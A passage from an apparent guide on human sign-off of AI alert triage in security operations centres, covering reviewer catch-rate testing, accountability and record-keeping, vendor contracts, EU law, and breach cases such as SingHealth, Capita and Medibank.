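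Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed about 1.2 million projected images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to score one person reliably. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. They used 0.7 as the minimum for a first indication and recommended at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person.

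On average, a screener had to see 125 images for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The Spearman–Brown formula, which described the airport's data well, predicts reliability for other numbers. If a test has reliability *r* and becomes *k* times as long, the new reliability is:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Cutting the test from 125 images to 50 (*k* = 0.4) reduces its reliability from 0.7 to about 0.48. Chance would account for more than half of the differences between people's scores.

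A SOC will struggle to reach these numbers for individual analysts. At five planted errors a day across the team, giving ten analysts 100 each would take 200 days. The numbers may also not transfer exactly, because security alerts differ from X-ray images. A team should still treat its catch rate as a score for the whole process and not punish an analyst for a few misses.

The airport scores partly reflected real ability. Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for projected images. The scores were good for comparing screeners or following a trend, but they overstated how many real threats screeners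 would find.

Part of the reason may be that projected threats can look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which screeners considered about a third of the images at one airport unrealistic. A planted security alert could also look fake, for instance if it contains an account name that nobody recognizes.

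The test also became less informative as scores rose. By the last six months, the airport needed 189 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, up from 93 at the start, because so many screeners scored near the maximum. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognize the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. A SOC that keeps planting the same few phishing emails will have the same problem.

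Immediate feedback can also make screeners less careful. If they only ever see false threats, they may assume a suspicious bag is safe as soon as the system tells them it contains no projected image. In a SOC, an analyst who reopens an alert and doesn't get a "this was a test" message might relax in the same way. The team could avoid this by revealing planted errors only after the analyst has finished investigating.

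### Can sign-off make a weak system look safe?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human oversight can legitimize flawed systems. He says most research suggests that people can't reliably correct an algorithm's errors, so policies that assume otherwise create a false sense of security. This makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm and reduces the accountability of the vendors and policymakers behind it.

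Green writes about governments, but the running example shows how this could happen in a SOC. Under the sample policy, reviewers catch about a third of the AI's wrong closures. Suppose management accepts a cheaper AI that misses 10% of attack alerts instead of 5%, because people sign the risky closures anyway. The cheaper AI would make about 219 wrong closures a year, and reviewers would leave 145 uncorrected. The better AI would leave only 110 with no human review at all, so using sign-off to justify the cheaper one would make the company less safe.

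Unreliable oversight can still be worth having. Analysts who catch only 54% of wrong closures stop attacks that would otherwise continue. Whether that justifies the cost depends on which alerts they review, and Green's first step doesn't settle the question.

Green's second step is strongest when nobody has measured how well the oversight works. A team that knows its catch rate has much less excuse for a false sense of security. But measurement alone wouldn't stop management from buying the cheaper AI. The company would also need a rule that the AI must meet its miss-rate limit without human review. Sign-off could then reduce the remaining risk, and nobody could use it to excuse a worse system. Without such a rule, Green's objection seems right even for a team with a respectable catch rate, and the analyst who signed may be blamed for a purchase that someone else approved.

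### What to do when the test fails

Suppose reviewers of sensitive closures catch 11 of 50 planted errors, or 22%. The interval runs from about 13% to 35%, entirely below the 37% pass mark. Before changing anything, the team should look at the 39 errors the reviewers missed.

If the decisive fact was on the screen in most of these cases, reviewers probably need fewer reviews and more time for each. The team could stop reviewing the less risky half of the sensitive closures and spend six minutes on each of the rest instead of three. Suppose the dropped half contains a third of the wrong closures. The catch rate on the remaining half would then have to rise from 22% to 33% for reviewers to find as many attacks as before; otherwise, the change would only make the same failure less visible.

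Giving reviewers more time may not help much by itself if the decisive fact was in a log that nobody opened. The team should first give reviewers a list of the searches each alert type requires, and have the review tool show which of them the AI skipped.

If most misses come late in a shift, rotation is the obvious thing to try. Screeners at the airport Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position about every 20 minutes. The evidence that rotation would help security analysts is weak, so the team should test it. The team would need about 200 planted errors, split evenly between early and late in the shift, to distinguish a 60% catch rate early from a 40% rate late. Planting five a day would take 40 days.

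If the catch rate stays below the pass mark after these changes, the team should end the sign-off openly by telling whoever accepted the risk, letting the AI close the alerts under its own name, and no longer recording a human approval. Keeping the signature because it looks reassuring would preserve the false sense of security that Green describes.

Ending this sign-off also frees 6.8 hours a day, or about 81 more seconds for each of the 300 escalated alerts. At the phishing trial's rate, analysts wrongly reject 12% of the attacks that the AI correctly escalates. If the extra time reduced this to 10%, the team would catch another 0.11 attack alerts a day. That is more than three times as many as reviewers find by signing sensitive closures with a 22% catch rate. The team can test whether the extra time helps this much by also planting simulated attacks among the escalated alerts.

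## Assigning responsibility and keeping records before anything is missed

When an analyst approves closing an alert that turns out to be a real attack, the sign-off is the easiest record to find afterward. Other people decided, often months earlier, which AI to buy, which alerts it could close and how much time the analyst had. If the company doesn't record who made those decisions, the analyst may be held responsible for all of them.

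### Who decides what

Six decisions lie behind a signed closure. The table suggests owners for them in the running example's company:

| Decision | Suggested owner | What the owner should keep on file |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the AI | Head of security | Results on simulated attacks, and the highest miss rate the company will accept without human review |
| Setting thresholds | SOC manager | Each cutoff, the costs it assumes and the date it last changed |
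| Choosing what closes automatically | The executive who accepts the risk | The expected number of wrong closures left uncorrected |
| Supplying logs | Head of security engineering | Which logs arrive, how late, and how long the company keeps them |
| Staffing the reviews | Whoever sets the SOC's budget | Expected reviews, minutes per review and usable hours |
| Signing | The analyst | The records opened and the reason for agreeing |

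Each decision needs one named owner. In *AI Governance in the SOC*, Camilotti describes companies where the board believes the security chief is responsible for the AI's mistakes, while the security chief believes the legal department has dealt with them in the vendor's contract. Camilotti gives no figures on how common this is.

A signature can hide the first five decisions even when the analyst works carefully. The sample policy leaves about 72 wrong closures a year uncorrected. The AI makes about 40 of these by itself, and analysts sign the other 32 because they catch only 54% of the errors they review. Covering ten shifts a day takes about 17 full-time analysts working 220 shifts a year, so each signs roughly two wrong closures a year.

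Suppose management buys the cheaper AI, which misses 10% of attacks instead of 5%. Each analyst would sign about four wrong closures a year without being any less careful. If the company instead cut staff and the catch rate fell to 20%, the number of wrongly signed closures would rise from 32 to about 55. In both cases, the only visible change would be more mistakes under the analysts' names.

Understaffing can also cause a failure before anyone signs off on an alert. According to Slaughter and May's *Preventing Core Technical Failures*, a high-priority alert at Capita waited 58 hours against a one-hour target because the SOC was short of staff, a known problem.

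### What a closure record should contain

Suppose the account in the Lyon and Warsaw alert belonged to an administrator, so the sample policy required a signature. Suppose also that the Warsaw login came from an intruder who used the company's own VPN and registered a new login method. A minimal record of the closure might read "False positive. Approved, analyst 7, 10:14." An investigator could learn from this record whom to blame, but almost nothing else.

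A fuller record, with invented entries, could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and instructions | Vendor's model, version 4.2; team's instructions, version 31 |
| Searches and results | Login records: same browser in both cities. VPN list: Warsaw address found. Audit log, new login methods: no results |
| Missing data | Latest audit-log event from any user: 8:52 |
| AI's verdict | False positive, high confidence, 10:06 |
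| What the analyst saw | AI's summary and login records, but not the audit log |
| Time spent | 41 seconds |
| Workload | 31 closures waiting; two analysts on duty, four planned |
| Analyst's reason | "Warsaw address is on the VPN list" |
| Rules in force | Administrator closures need a signature (owner: head of security). A log counts as missing after two hours without events (owner: head of security engineering) |

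The audit log had stopped 74 minutes before the verdict, but the software didn't report it as missing because the threshold was two hours. The shift was also two analysts short. The analyst is still partly responsible, because they signed off in less than the 47-second minimum suggested earlier and didn't open the audit log. But the investigator also has questions for the people who set the threshold and staffed the shift.

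The record has to include copies of the search results, because the same search may return something different later. If the delayed audit events arrived at 11:00, a search at noon would find the new login method, and the analyst would seem to have ignored evidence that wasn't there at 10:14.

Rerunning the AI is no substitute for a record of its original output, because the vendor may have changed the model and a language model can give different answers to the same question. The model may also belong to another company. Prophet Security's *Master Services Agreement* defines AI output as something its service generates in combination with a third party's generative AI. Customers should therefore ask for the version of the underlying model as well as the version of the product.

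Ordinary software should log the searches, since the AI's account of its own work can be wrong. Camilotti recommends recording the AI's reasoning too. That reasoning is worth keeping mainly because it shows what the analyst read. It is weaker evidence of what led the model to its verdict. The AI's text should be stored separately from the analyst's edits. Otherwise, when an analyst deletes the AI's statements of uncertainty, as happened on 26 tickets at the university SOC, nobody can later tell they were there.

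Alerts that the AI closes by itself need the same record, but it should name the person who allowed automatic closure instead of an analyst. At 200 kilobytes per record, 3,000 alerts a day produce about 220 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. The team should keep the records where neither an intruder nor the SOC can alter them, and for at least as long as an intrusion might go unnoticed.

### When a company relies on an outside provider

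An Australian case shows that there are limits to how much of this a company can avoid by paying a specialist to investigate, although the case involved human investigators and a known ransomware attack instead of AI triage.

Australian Clinical Labs, a large pathology company, bought the assets of a smaller one, Medlab, in December 2021. Two months later, the criminal group Quantum attacked Medlab's computers and threatened to publish stolen data within 48 hours. Australian Clinical Labs relied on an outside security company, StickmanCyber, which called the threat "merely a scare tactic" and spent 44.5 hours investigating. In March 2022, the chief information officer told the board that "no exfiltration of data was detected out of the network". In June, 86 gigabytes of stolen data, including health information, appeared on the dark web. The attack affected more than 223,000 people.

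In the Federal Court judgment *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)*, Halley (2025) found that StickmanCyber's investigation was inadequate. StickmanCyber monitored only 3 of at least 127 affected computers and reviewed only one firewall log, which it first opened about four hours after the ransom demand appeared. Medlab's firewalls kept logs for just one hour, so the log probably no longer covered the attack. Finding no trace of stolen data was therefore very weak evidence that none had been stolen, as it is when an AI's search finds nothing.

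The company had to pay a A$5.8 million penalty. Of this, A$4.2 million was for failing to take reasonable steps to protect the data, A$800,000 for the inadequate assessment and A$800,000 for notifying the regulator too late. Halley cited an earlier ruling that a company can't discharge a duty to take reasonable steps by delegating it "and doing nothing more".

How far this goes is open to argument. Fairbairn and Wolbers (2025) conclude in a law firm's analysis, *Landmark decision*, that an organization will be liable for breaches of the Privacy Act that result from its provider's inadequate investigation. The judge reasoned somewhat more narrowly that relying on StickmanCyber alone was unreasonable because Australian Clinical Labs knew how limited the investigation had been. A company that had no way of knowing might have a better defense, but it would probably have to explain why it couldn't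 check. The judge also criticized Australian Clinical Labs for relying too heavily on outside providers and lacking adequate procedures of its own.

A company that uses an AI agent often has this kind of knowledge. If the activity log shows that the agent closed an alert without searching the audit logs, the company can hardly claim that it couldn't have known. Buying the service from a managed provider doesn't obviously change this.

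Halley also noted in the judgment that "reasonable steps" doesn't mean the best possible steps, or every reasonable step. A company that leaves some closures unreviewed could therefore have a good defense if it can show how it chose them and how it tests the AI. But this was the first civil penalty case under Australia's Privacy Act, and the company had admitted the breaches and agreed to the penalty, so nobody argued the other side. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow the judgment.

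### What vendor contracts say about errors

The published terms of several providers suggest that AI-based managed services do not transfer accountability from the customer to the provider, although EM360Tech (2026) says in an industry report on AI for SOCs that these services offer the "accountability transfer that organizations require".

Binary Defense, a managed security provider, makes the client "solely responsible" for its use of the AI's output and for "decisions made based on the Output". Approving an AI verdict looks very much like such a decision, so the client's sign-off may help the provider argue that a mistaken verdict was the client's responsibility. That argument would be weaker if the provider's own staff had signed off.

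The general terms of CrowdStrike, a large security vendor, define an error as "a reproducible failure of a Product to perform in substantial conformity" with its documentation. One wrongly closed alert may not qualify, because the agent might give the right verdict when someone tries to reproduce the mistake, and documentation rarely promises that every verdict will be right. The terms also make customers responsible for all activity under their user accounts, which would include an analyst's approvals.

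CrowdStrike forbids customers to publish performance data about its products, but lets them compare the products with others for their own use. A customer can therefore measure the miss rate privately but can't publish it. If other vendors have similar terms, this may be one reason independent miss rates are so hard to find.

Disclaimers can also differ between parts of the same service. eSentire's *CrowdStrike License Add-Ons* (2025) covers CrowdStrike products that eSentire resells. eSentire supplies these products "as-is", doesn't guarantee that they will work, and sends some customers to CrowdStrike for troubleshooting. These terms don't set out what eSentire promises about its own monitoring.

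Some providers accept part of the cost. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Complete Warranty* (2021) covers certain expenses after a security incident, up to a cap, but excludes incidents that had already begun. Apart from this and any warranty in the customer's main contract, the service comes "AS IS". The document is five years old, so a buyer should check the current version.

Even a generous contract shifts only financial losses to the vendor. If a vendor agrees to pay for its AI's mistakes up to one year's fees of $300,000, the customer still bears 94% of the loss from an intrusion that costs $4.99 million, IBM's average for a breach. The customer also keeps its duties to regulators and to the people whose data it holds.

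Both CrowdStrike and Prophet Security let a separately agreed contract replace their published terms, so a large customer may be able to negotiate. It could probably obtain advance notice of model changes, permission to run simulated attacks and a full export of the closure records more easily than unlimited liability. These terms would also help the customer prevent a loss.

### Management's duties under EU law

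The main EU cybersecurity laws place responsibility on an organization's management. The NIS2 directive covers "essential" and "important" entities in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. Under Article 20, their management bodies must approve the organization's security measures and oversee how it carries them out. Member states must make it possible to hold those bodies liable if the organization breaks the rules on security measures. Managers must also take training.

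The minimum measures in Article 21 include incident handling, supplier security and procedures to assess whether the measures work. The article doesn't mention AI or planted errors, but a board that approves human sign-off as a security measure and never asks for the catch rate would have trouble showing that it assesses whether sign-off works.

Under NIS2, authorities can temporarily suspend the chief executive of an essential entity that fails to comply with enforcement measures (DLA Piper, 2025). Senior managers of both essential and important entities can be personally liable. NIS2 is a directive, so the details depend on each country's law. Signing off on an alert doesn't transfer the managers' duties to the analyst, but NIS2 doesn't protect the analyst from dismissal.

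Banks, insurers and other financial companies have a stricter law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies directly in every member state. It requires the management body to "bear the ultimate responsibility" for managing the company's information and communication technology (ICT) risks (Advisera's *Article 5*). Management must set clear roles and responsibilities for all ICT-related functions (CMS's *EU’s DORA regulation*). It must also provide appropriate resources and determine how much risk the company will tolerate (*DORA*, a page from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA).

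These duties closely match the staffing and automatic-closure decisions in the table of owners. A bank whose board has never seen the expected number of wrong closures can't easily claim to have set a tolerance for them.

### Does the AI Act require human oversight of alert triage?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended much of the Act but did not change the wording of either article.

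Both articles apply only to high-risk AI, and most SOC triage tools probably are not high-risk. The closest high-risk category covers "safety components" of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply, but Recital 55 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components intended only for cybersecurity.

The European Commission's guidance page *Critical Infrastructure* gives an example very close to AI triage, an AI system that watches an electricity grid's communication networks and alerts security staff to possible intrusions, and places it outside the category. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) adds that the category covers only organizations that a government has formally designated as critical. Both rely on draft guidelines, so the details could still change.

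The exclusion is less certain for an AI agent that can act. The system in the European Commission's example operates independently of the technology that controls the physical grid, unlike an agent with permission to isolate a control computer at a power station. The Act's definition of a safety component has always included components whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property, and the July 2026 amendments kept this. An operator could reasonably argue that the agent's purpose is only cybersecurity, but it should get legal advice before relying on that argument. A tool that rates employees' behavior, for instance to find insider threats, needs a separate check because the Act also has a high-risk category for AI that monitors workers.

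Article 14 duties would not yet apply even to a high-risk triage tool. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. They postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Older guides, including Camilotti's, still give August 2026. McCann FitzGerald notes that Annex III systems in use before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

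Article 4 of the EU AI Act already applies to ordinary SOCs. It requires every organization that uses AI in its work to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate it, though the amended version doesn't require any particular level of knowledge. A SOC could sensibly comply by training analysts on the errors its own agent makes, such as treating an empty search result as evidence of safety.

For most SOCs, then, the AI Act doesn't require a person to sign each closure, and NIS2 and DORA don't specifically require it either. A company that wants signatures has to justify them by the attacks they help catch.

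### Should a named analyst sign?

Recording the name of the person who signed off on an alert tells investigators whom to ask about what was on the screen and why it looked convincing. Signing by name may also make reviewers more careful. It might counteract the weaker sense of accountability that worried some of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed, although the interviews didn't test whether it does.

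The argument against holding analysts personally responsible for wrong closures is that they control only a small part of the result. Each analyst signs about two wrong closures a year, and if the company treats these as personal failures, analysts will probably protect themselves by reopening more alerts. Suppose they normally reopen 14% of harmless closures, as in the phishing trial, and fear of blame doubles that rate. Among the 135 sensitive closures, they would reopen about 19 more harmless alerts a day, which would take more than three hours at ten minutes each. They might also catch more attacks, but the team could plan a better use for those hours.

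A named signature is still worthwhile if it covers only what the analyst checked. For example, the closure record should show "I compared the browser and the VPN list and found no sign of an attack" rather than "This alert is harmless," which also covers logs the analyst may not have seen. The record should name the owners of the rules in force too.

The most important protection for analysts is the right to refuse a queue they can't review properly. The running example's team needs this right every night. At eight minutes each, the night's 100 escalations take more than the 12 usable hours its two analysts have, and about 45 sensitive closures also arrive. If those closures must be signed by morning too, the analysts will either sign them almost unread or neglect the escalations.

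If the analysts had a right to refuse, they would mark those closures "not reviewed" and pass them to a named manager on call. The manager could bring in another analyst, leave the alerts open for the day shift, or close them under the manager's own name. Leaving them until morning gives an attacker more time, so someone with the authority to accept that risk should make the choice. If analysts refused every night, whoever sets the budget would also see that the staffing plan doesn't work.

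A simple calculation should determine when analysts may refuse alerts, so that a tired analyst doesn't have to argue the case. If the number of waiting alerts multiplied by the agreed review time per alert exceeds the usable time left in the shift, the analyst may hand over the excess. Managers should not penalize anyone for doing so or set targets for the number of approvals.

Analysts also need training and access to the relevant logs before they sign off on anything. At Australian Clinical Labs, the team leader first put in charge of responding to a cyberattack had no incident-response training and had never seen the company's instructions for such attacks. Those instructions didn't clearly define who was responsible for what.

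Finally, the company should promise in writing not to discipline analysts for honest mistakes, and to let them see and correct the record of an alert's closure before anyone uses it against them. The promise shouldn't cover an analyst who claims to have checked a log they never opened.

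## Investigating a missed intrusion and deciding who answers for it

Suppose that three weeks after the Lyon and Warsaw login alert, the company in the running example finds its files for sale online. Investigators trace the theft to the administrator's account, then find that an analyst signed off on closing the alert at 10:14, after 41 seconds. Everyone now knows the alert pointed to a real intrusion, so the sign-off looks careless.

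To fairly judge the decision to close the alert, the company has to work out how the alert looked at the time. Before judging anyone's conduct, it should preserve the closure record, replay the alert using only what people knew then, ask whether a careful reviewer could have caught the intrusion in the time allowed, and search for similar closures. If the intruder may still be in the network, the company must contain the intrusion and search for related alerts without waiting for the other steps.

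The person who leads the inquiry should not have made any of the decisions under review. Here that rules out the head of security, the SOC manager and whoever sets the SOC's budget, so the lead would probably come from internal audit or from outside the company.

### Replaying the alert

Investigators should copy the closure record, the original logs, the queue and the staff rota within hours, and ask the AI vendor to keep its data on the case. The analyst should write down what they remember before hearing the findings, because knowing the outcome can change how people remember a decision.

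In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people rated an event's outcome as more predictable if they already knew it, even when he asked them to ignore that knowledge. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. The severity of an outcome also affects how people judge the care that preceded it. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anesthesiologists to assess the treatment in 21 cases that had gone wrong. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

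The obvious remedy is to ask people who don't know what happened. Suppose the investigators mix the Lyon and Warsaw closure with 29 harmless ones and give all 30 to 20 analysts who haven't heard about the theft. Ten of them see the original screen and get about 41 seconds per closure. The other ten get five minutes per closure and can search the logs. The logs must include only what was available at 10:14, not the audit events that arrived at 11:00.

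| Analysts with 41 seconds | Analysts with five minutes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few object | Few object | The evidence wasn't available, or reviewers don't know what to look for |
| Few object | Most object | Reviewers need more time or better tools |
| Most object | Most object | The analyst may have been careless |

Suppose 2 of the 10 hurried analysts object, compared with 9 of the 10 who have five minutes. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (about 6% to 51% and 60% to 98%), but they don't overlap, so the extra time and access almost certainly made a difference.

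A replay usually makes the alert look easier to catch than it was, because the volunteers know they are being tested and 1 closure in 30 is wrong instead of 1 in 900. If most of them still miss the attack, that is good evidence in the analyst's favor, but if most catch it, that is weaker evidence against the analyst.

The investigators also have to distinguish the time the analyst spent on the alert from the time the analyst had available. The shift had two analysts instead of four, and they didn't have enough time even for the escalations, so the 41 seconds spent closing this alert came out of time meant for escalations.

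### Looking for similar closures

The audit log has no entries from 8:52 to 11:00. At 2,700 closures a day, the AI closed about 240 alerts in that period, and any closure that relied on an empty audit search is suspect. Checking all 240 for five minutes each would take 20 hours. The investigators should also look for earlier gaps in the log, and for other closures where the AI treated a company VPN address as proof that a login was harmless.

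This search may find more of the intruder's activity. It also helps the company judge the analyst. If six colleagues signed off on similar closures that month, the mistake has little to do with one person.

### Separating mistakes from recklessness

Many hospitals and airlines use an approach called "just culture" to decide when to punish someone after an accident. In the version that the safety engineer David Marx popularized, the response depends on the kind of behavior:

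- **Human error** is a slip or an honest misjudgment, such as overlooking that the last audit event was more than an hour old. The organization supports the person and fixes whatever made the slip likely.
- **At-risk behavior** is a shortcut whose danger the person no longer notices, such as signing from the AI's summary because everyone on the shift does. The organization coaches the person and removes the reason for the shortcut.
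- **Reckless behavior** means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, such as recording a check of the audit log without opening it. This can justify discipline.

The psychologist James Reason recommended a further check, the substitution test, which is to consider whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same in that situation. The replay provides data for this test. Here it suggests that most colleagues would also have signed, so the analyst's mistake was at most at-risk behavior.

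One missed attack is weak evidence of carelessness in any case. Suppose 1 analyst in 10 barely checks and catches only 5% of wrong closures, while the other nine catch 54%. When an analyst misses one, the probability that they are the careless kind is:

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.46) ≈ 19%

The miss nearly doubles the probability that the analyst wasn't checking properly, but only to about one in five. If careful analysts caught 90% of wrong closures, the same miss would raise that probability to 51%. A team that has never measured its catch rate can't tell which case applies.

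Punishing analysts according to the damage mostly punishes bad luck. Under the sample policy, analysts sign about 320 wrong closures in ten years. If one leads to a serious loss, the analyst who signed it may have worked as carefully as those who signed the other 319. An analyst who records a check they never made deserves the same discipline whether or not the alert turns out to be an attack. The strongest objection to just culture is that it may look too lenient after a disaster, when victims reasonably expect someone to face consequences.

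Managers should get the same treatment. The owner of the two-hour threshold for missing logs may have made an honest misjudgment. A manager who left two of four shifts unfilled for months despite repeated warnings would have much more to explain.

### SingHealth

In 2018, attackers stole the personal details of about 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, a public healthcare group in Singapore, and repeatedly targeted the prime minister's records. A separate company, Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), ran SingHealth's computers. Healthcare IT News' *Staff lapses and IT system vulnerabilities are key reasons behind SingHealth cyberattack* places the theft between late June and early July.

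IHiS staff noticed the attack while it was happening. Mothership's *SingHealth cyber attack COI* (2018) quotes an employee's message to a group chat on 4 July, warning that the "attacker is already in our network" and that the team needed to escalate. By then staff knew of attempts to access 100,000 patient records. The security incident response manager didn't reply at once. He wanted more information before reporting to management, and on 6 July he wrote that once they escalated, "there will be no day, no night." He later testified that his mother had gone into hospital that day.

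The government set up a Committee of Inquiry, which heard 37 witnesses over 22 days. *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2019) reports the committee's finding that the attackers were highly skilled but that their success "was not inevitable." The committee criticized staff in key roles who failed to act on clear signs of an attack. It also found that IHiS staff in general lacked the training and resources to respond, that many of the technical weaknesses could have been fixed beforehand, and that SingHealth's management depended wholly on IHiS to assess its risks.

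IHiS's board then appointed a three-person panel to review its employees' conduct. Singapore's Ministry of Health (2019), in its *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry*, describes the panel's two tests, which were whether people had followed their job responsibilities and whether their action or inaction had contributed to the outcome. IHiS took these steps:

- It dismissed the response manager and the leader of the team that ran its Citrix servers, calling both negligent and non-compliant with orders. The team leader had the technical skills, but his approach to managing the servers had created unnecessary risks.
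- It demoted an information security officer who had misunderstood what counted as a security incident and had not followed the reporting procedure.
- It fined the dismissed employees' two supervisors.
- It imposed larger fines on the chief executive and four other senior managers for their collective responsibility.
- It commended three employees who had persistently followed up on the suspicious activity.

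Koh (2019), in *IHiS sacks two employees and imposes financial penalties on five senior management*, reports that IHiS called the managers' fines "significant" and the supervisors' "moderate", but gives no amounts. SingHealth's senior leaders volunteered for a financial penalty. The data protection regulator fined IHiS S$750,000 and SingHealth S$250,000.

The dismissal of the response manager is a difficult case under just culture. Misunderstanding what counts as an incident is an honest error, and the demoted officer made the same one. IHiS introduced clearer criteria for escalation after the attack, which suggests that the old ones had been unclear. But the manager's staff had warned him repeatedly, and his message suggests that he was thinking about the extra work, so his delay looks more like a choice than a mistake.

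The panel's second test is harder to defend, because a manager who ignored the same warnings about a harmless event would have contributed to no bad outcome and might have kept his job. The panel was also set up to examine IHiS's staff, not to judge the board that appointed it.

### Capita

The attack on Capita began with an alert that nobody opened in time. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, reconstructed the events of March 2023. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives these times:

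| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | An employee's computer downloads a malicious file |
| 22 March, 08:00 | Security software raises a high-priority alert |
| 22 March, about 08:50 | The SOC receives a "missed SLA" notice about its response target |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The attacker logs in with a powerful administrator account |
| 24 March, 18:07 | The SOC isolates the computer |
| 29 March, 17:26 | The attacker starts copying data out of the network |
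| 31 March | The attacker deploys ransomware and starts resetting passwords, affecting 59,359 accounts |

The attacker took nearly a terabyte of data, including records on 6.6 million people. Some of these contained health information, criminal records or bank details.

Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, but took more than 58 hours to respond to this one. The alert was easy to understand, with phrases such as "Threat Alert – High" and "Privilege Escalation", and came with a procedure for the analyst to follow. The ICO concluded that a response within one hour, or even four, would probably have confined the attack to one computer.

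Capita blamed its slow response on an unusually high number of alerts. High-priority alerts did double in March 2023, but the SOC had been slow for months. From November 2022 to March 2023, it met its response-time target for only 19% to 29% of high-priority alerts each month, and it did worse in December and January, when there were far fewer alerts, than in March. It often had one analyst per shift, while the ICO considered three typical for an organization of Capita's size. Since about three in four high-priority alerts were handled late, a different analyst under the same conditions would probably have been late too.

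Senior management knew about the problem. Someone made a case for more investment in September 2022, and Capita approved it in January 2023, two months before the attack.

Capita also argued that the one-hour target was an internal aspiration and that the ICO should not judge it by that target. The ICO replied that it had to assess the security measures Capita actually used. It compared the target with those of 16 other SOC services, which averaged just over an hour. Capita also said that its software had stopped the malicious process immediately. The ICO noted that Capita hadn't mentioned this in its earlier answers, and that the process had run long enough to install the attacker's tools.

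Capita missed other opportunities too. When the SOC isolated the computer, the attacker already controlled an administrator account elsewhere, but the theft was still almost five days away. Under the SOC's procedure, analysts were supposed to find out how far an attack had spread, and the ICO couldn't establish whether anyone had. Tiered administrator accounts would have made it harder for the attacker to move from one computer to the rest of the network, but Capita hadn't set them up. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), this weakness had been flagged at least three times.

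The ICO fined Capita plc £8 million and its pensions subsidiary £6 million. It had proposed £45 million. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the ICO's final calculation started at about £58 million. The ICO cut this to about £20 million, partly because the two companies belong to the same group and partly because of Capita's finances and admission of liability. A settlement, in which Capita agreed not to appeal, brought the total to £14 million.

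### Who paid, and the moral crumple zone

| Who | SingHealth | Capita |
|---|---|---|
| Staff close to the warnings or servers | IHiS dismissed two and demoted one | No fine from the regulator |
| Supervisors | IHiS fined two | No fine from the regulator |
| Senior management | IHiS fined five; SingHealth's leaders volunteered for a penalty | No fine from the regulator |
| Organizations | S$1 million in total | £14 million in total |

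Much of the difference comes from who was judging. IHiS's board, as the employer, could discipline its staff. The ICO was enforcing duties on organizations that control or process personal data, so it could not have penalized an ordinary analyst. Its penalty therefore doesn't show whether Capita disciplined anyone internally.

Analysts may fear becoming what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to land on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organization behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France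 Flight 447.

SingHealth fits this only partly. The two people who lost their jobs ranked below the senior managers, who were fined but kept theirs. But the two had real authority, since the response manager could have escalated the incident and the team leader was responsible for the servers. Some of the employees with the least power received letters of commendation.

Capita's public penalty did not fit the pattern of a moral crumple zone, in which blame falls on a person who had little control. The lone analyst on shift had the least control, but the regulator blamed the staffing. Regulators' cases are unlikely to reveal moral crumple zones, however, because the law directs regulators toward organizations. If companies do blame analysts unfairly, they probably do it in disciplinary meetings that outsiders never hear about. SingHealth's disciplinary action became known because of a public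 inquiry.

Neither case involved an AI verdict, and Elish's argument should apply more strongly to cases that do. At Capita, investigators saw that an alert had waited 58 hours, which led them to ask about staffing. If an AI had closed the alert within a minute and an analyst had signed off, the record would have shown a wrong decision under the analyst's name and no delay to prompt those questions.

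### Medibank

A pending Australian case may show how a court treats alerts that someone received but didn't act on. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) sued Medibank, a large health insurer, after a criminal stole data from it in 2022 and published some of it. The OAIC's *Concise Statement* (2024) alleges that the attacker used a contractor's stolen password to log in to Medibank's VPN, which didn't require a second proof of identity.

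It also alleges that security software sent several alerts about the attacker to a Medibank security mailbox around 24 and 25 August 2022, and that neither Medibank nor its service provider properly triaged or escalated them. More alerts followed, but Medibank's team didn't triage a related high-severity incident until 11 October, about 48 days after the first alerts. The team didn't learn until at least 16 October that the attacker had taken customer data. By then, the attacker had taken about 520 gigabytes of data.

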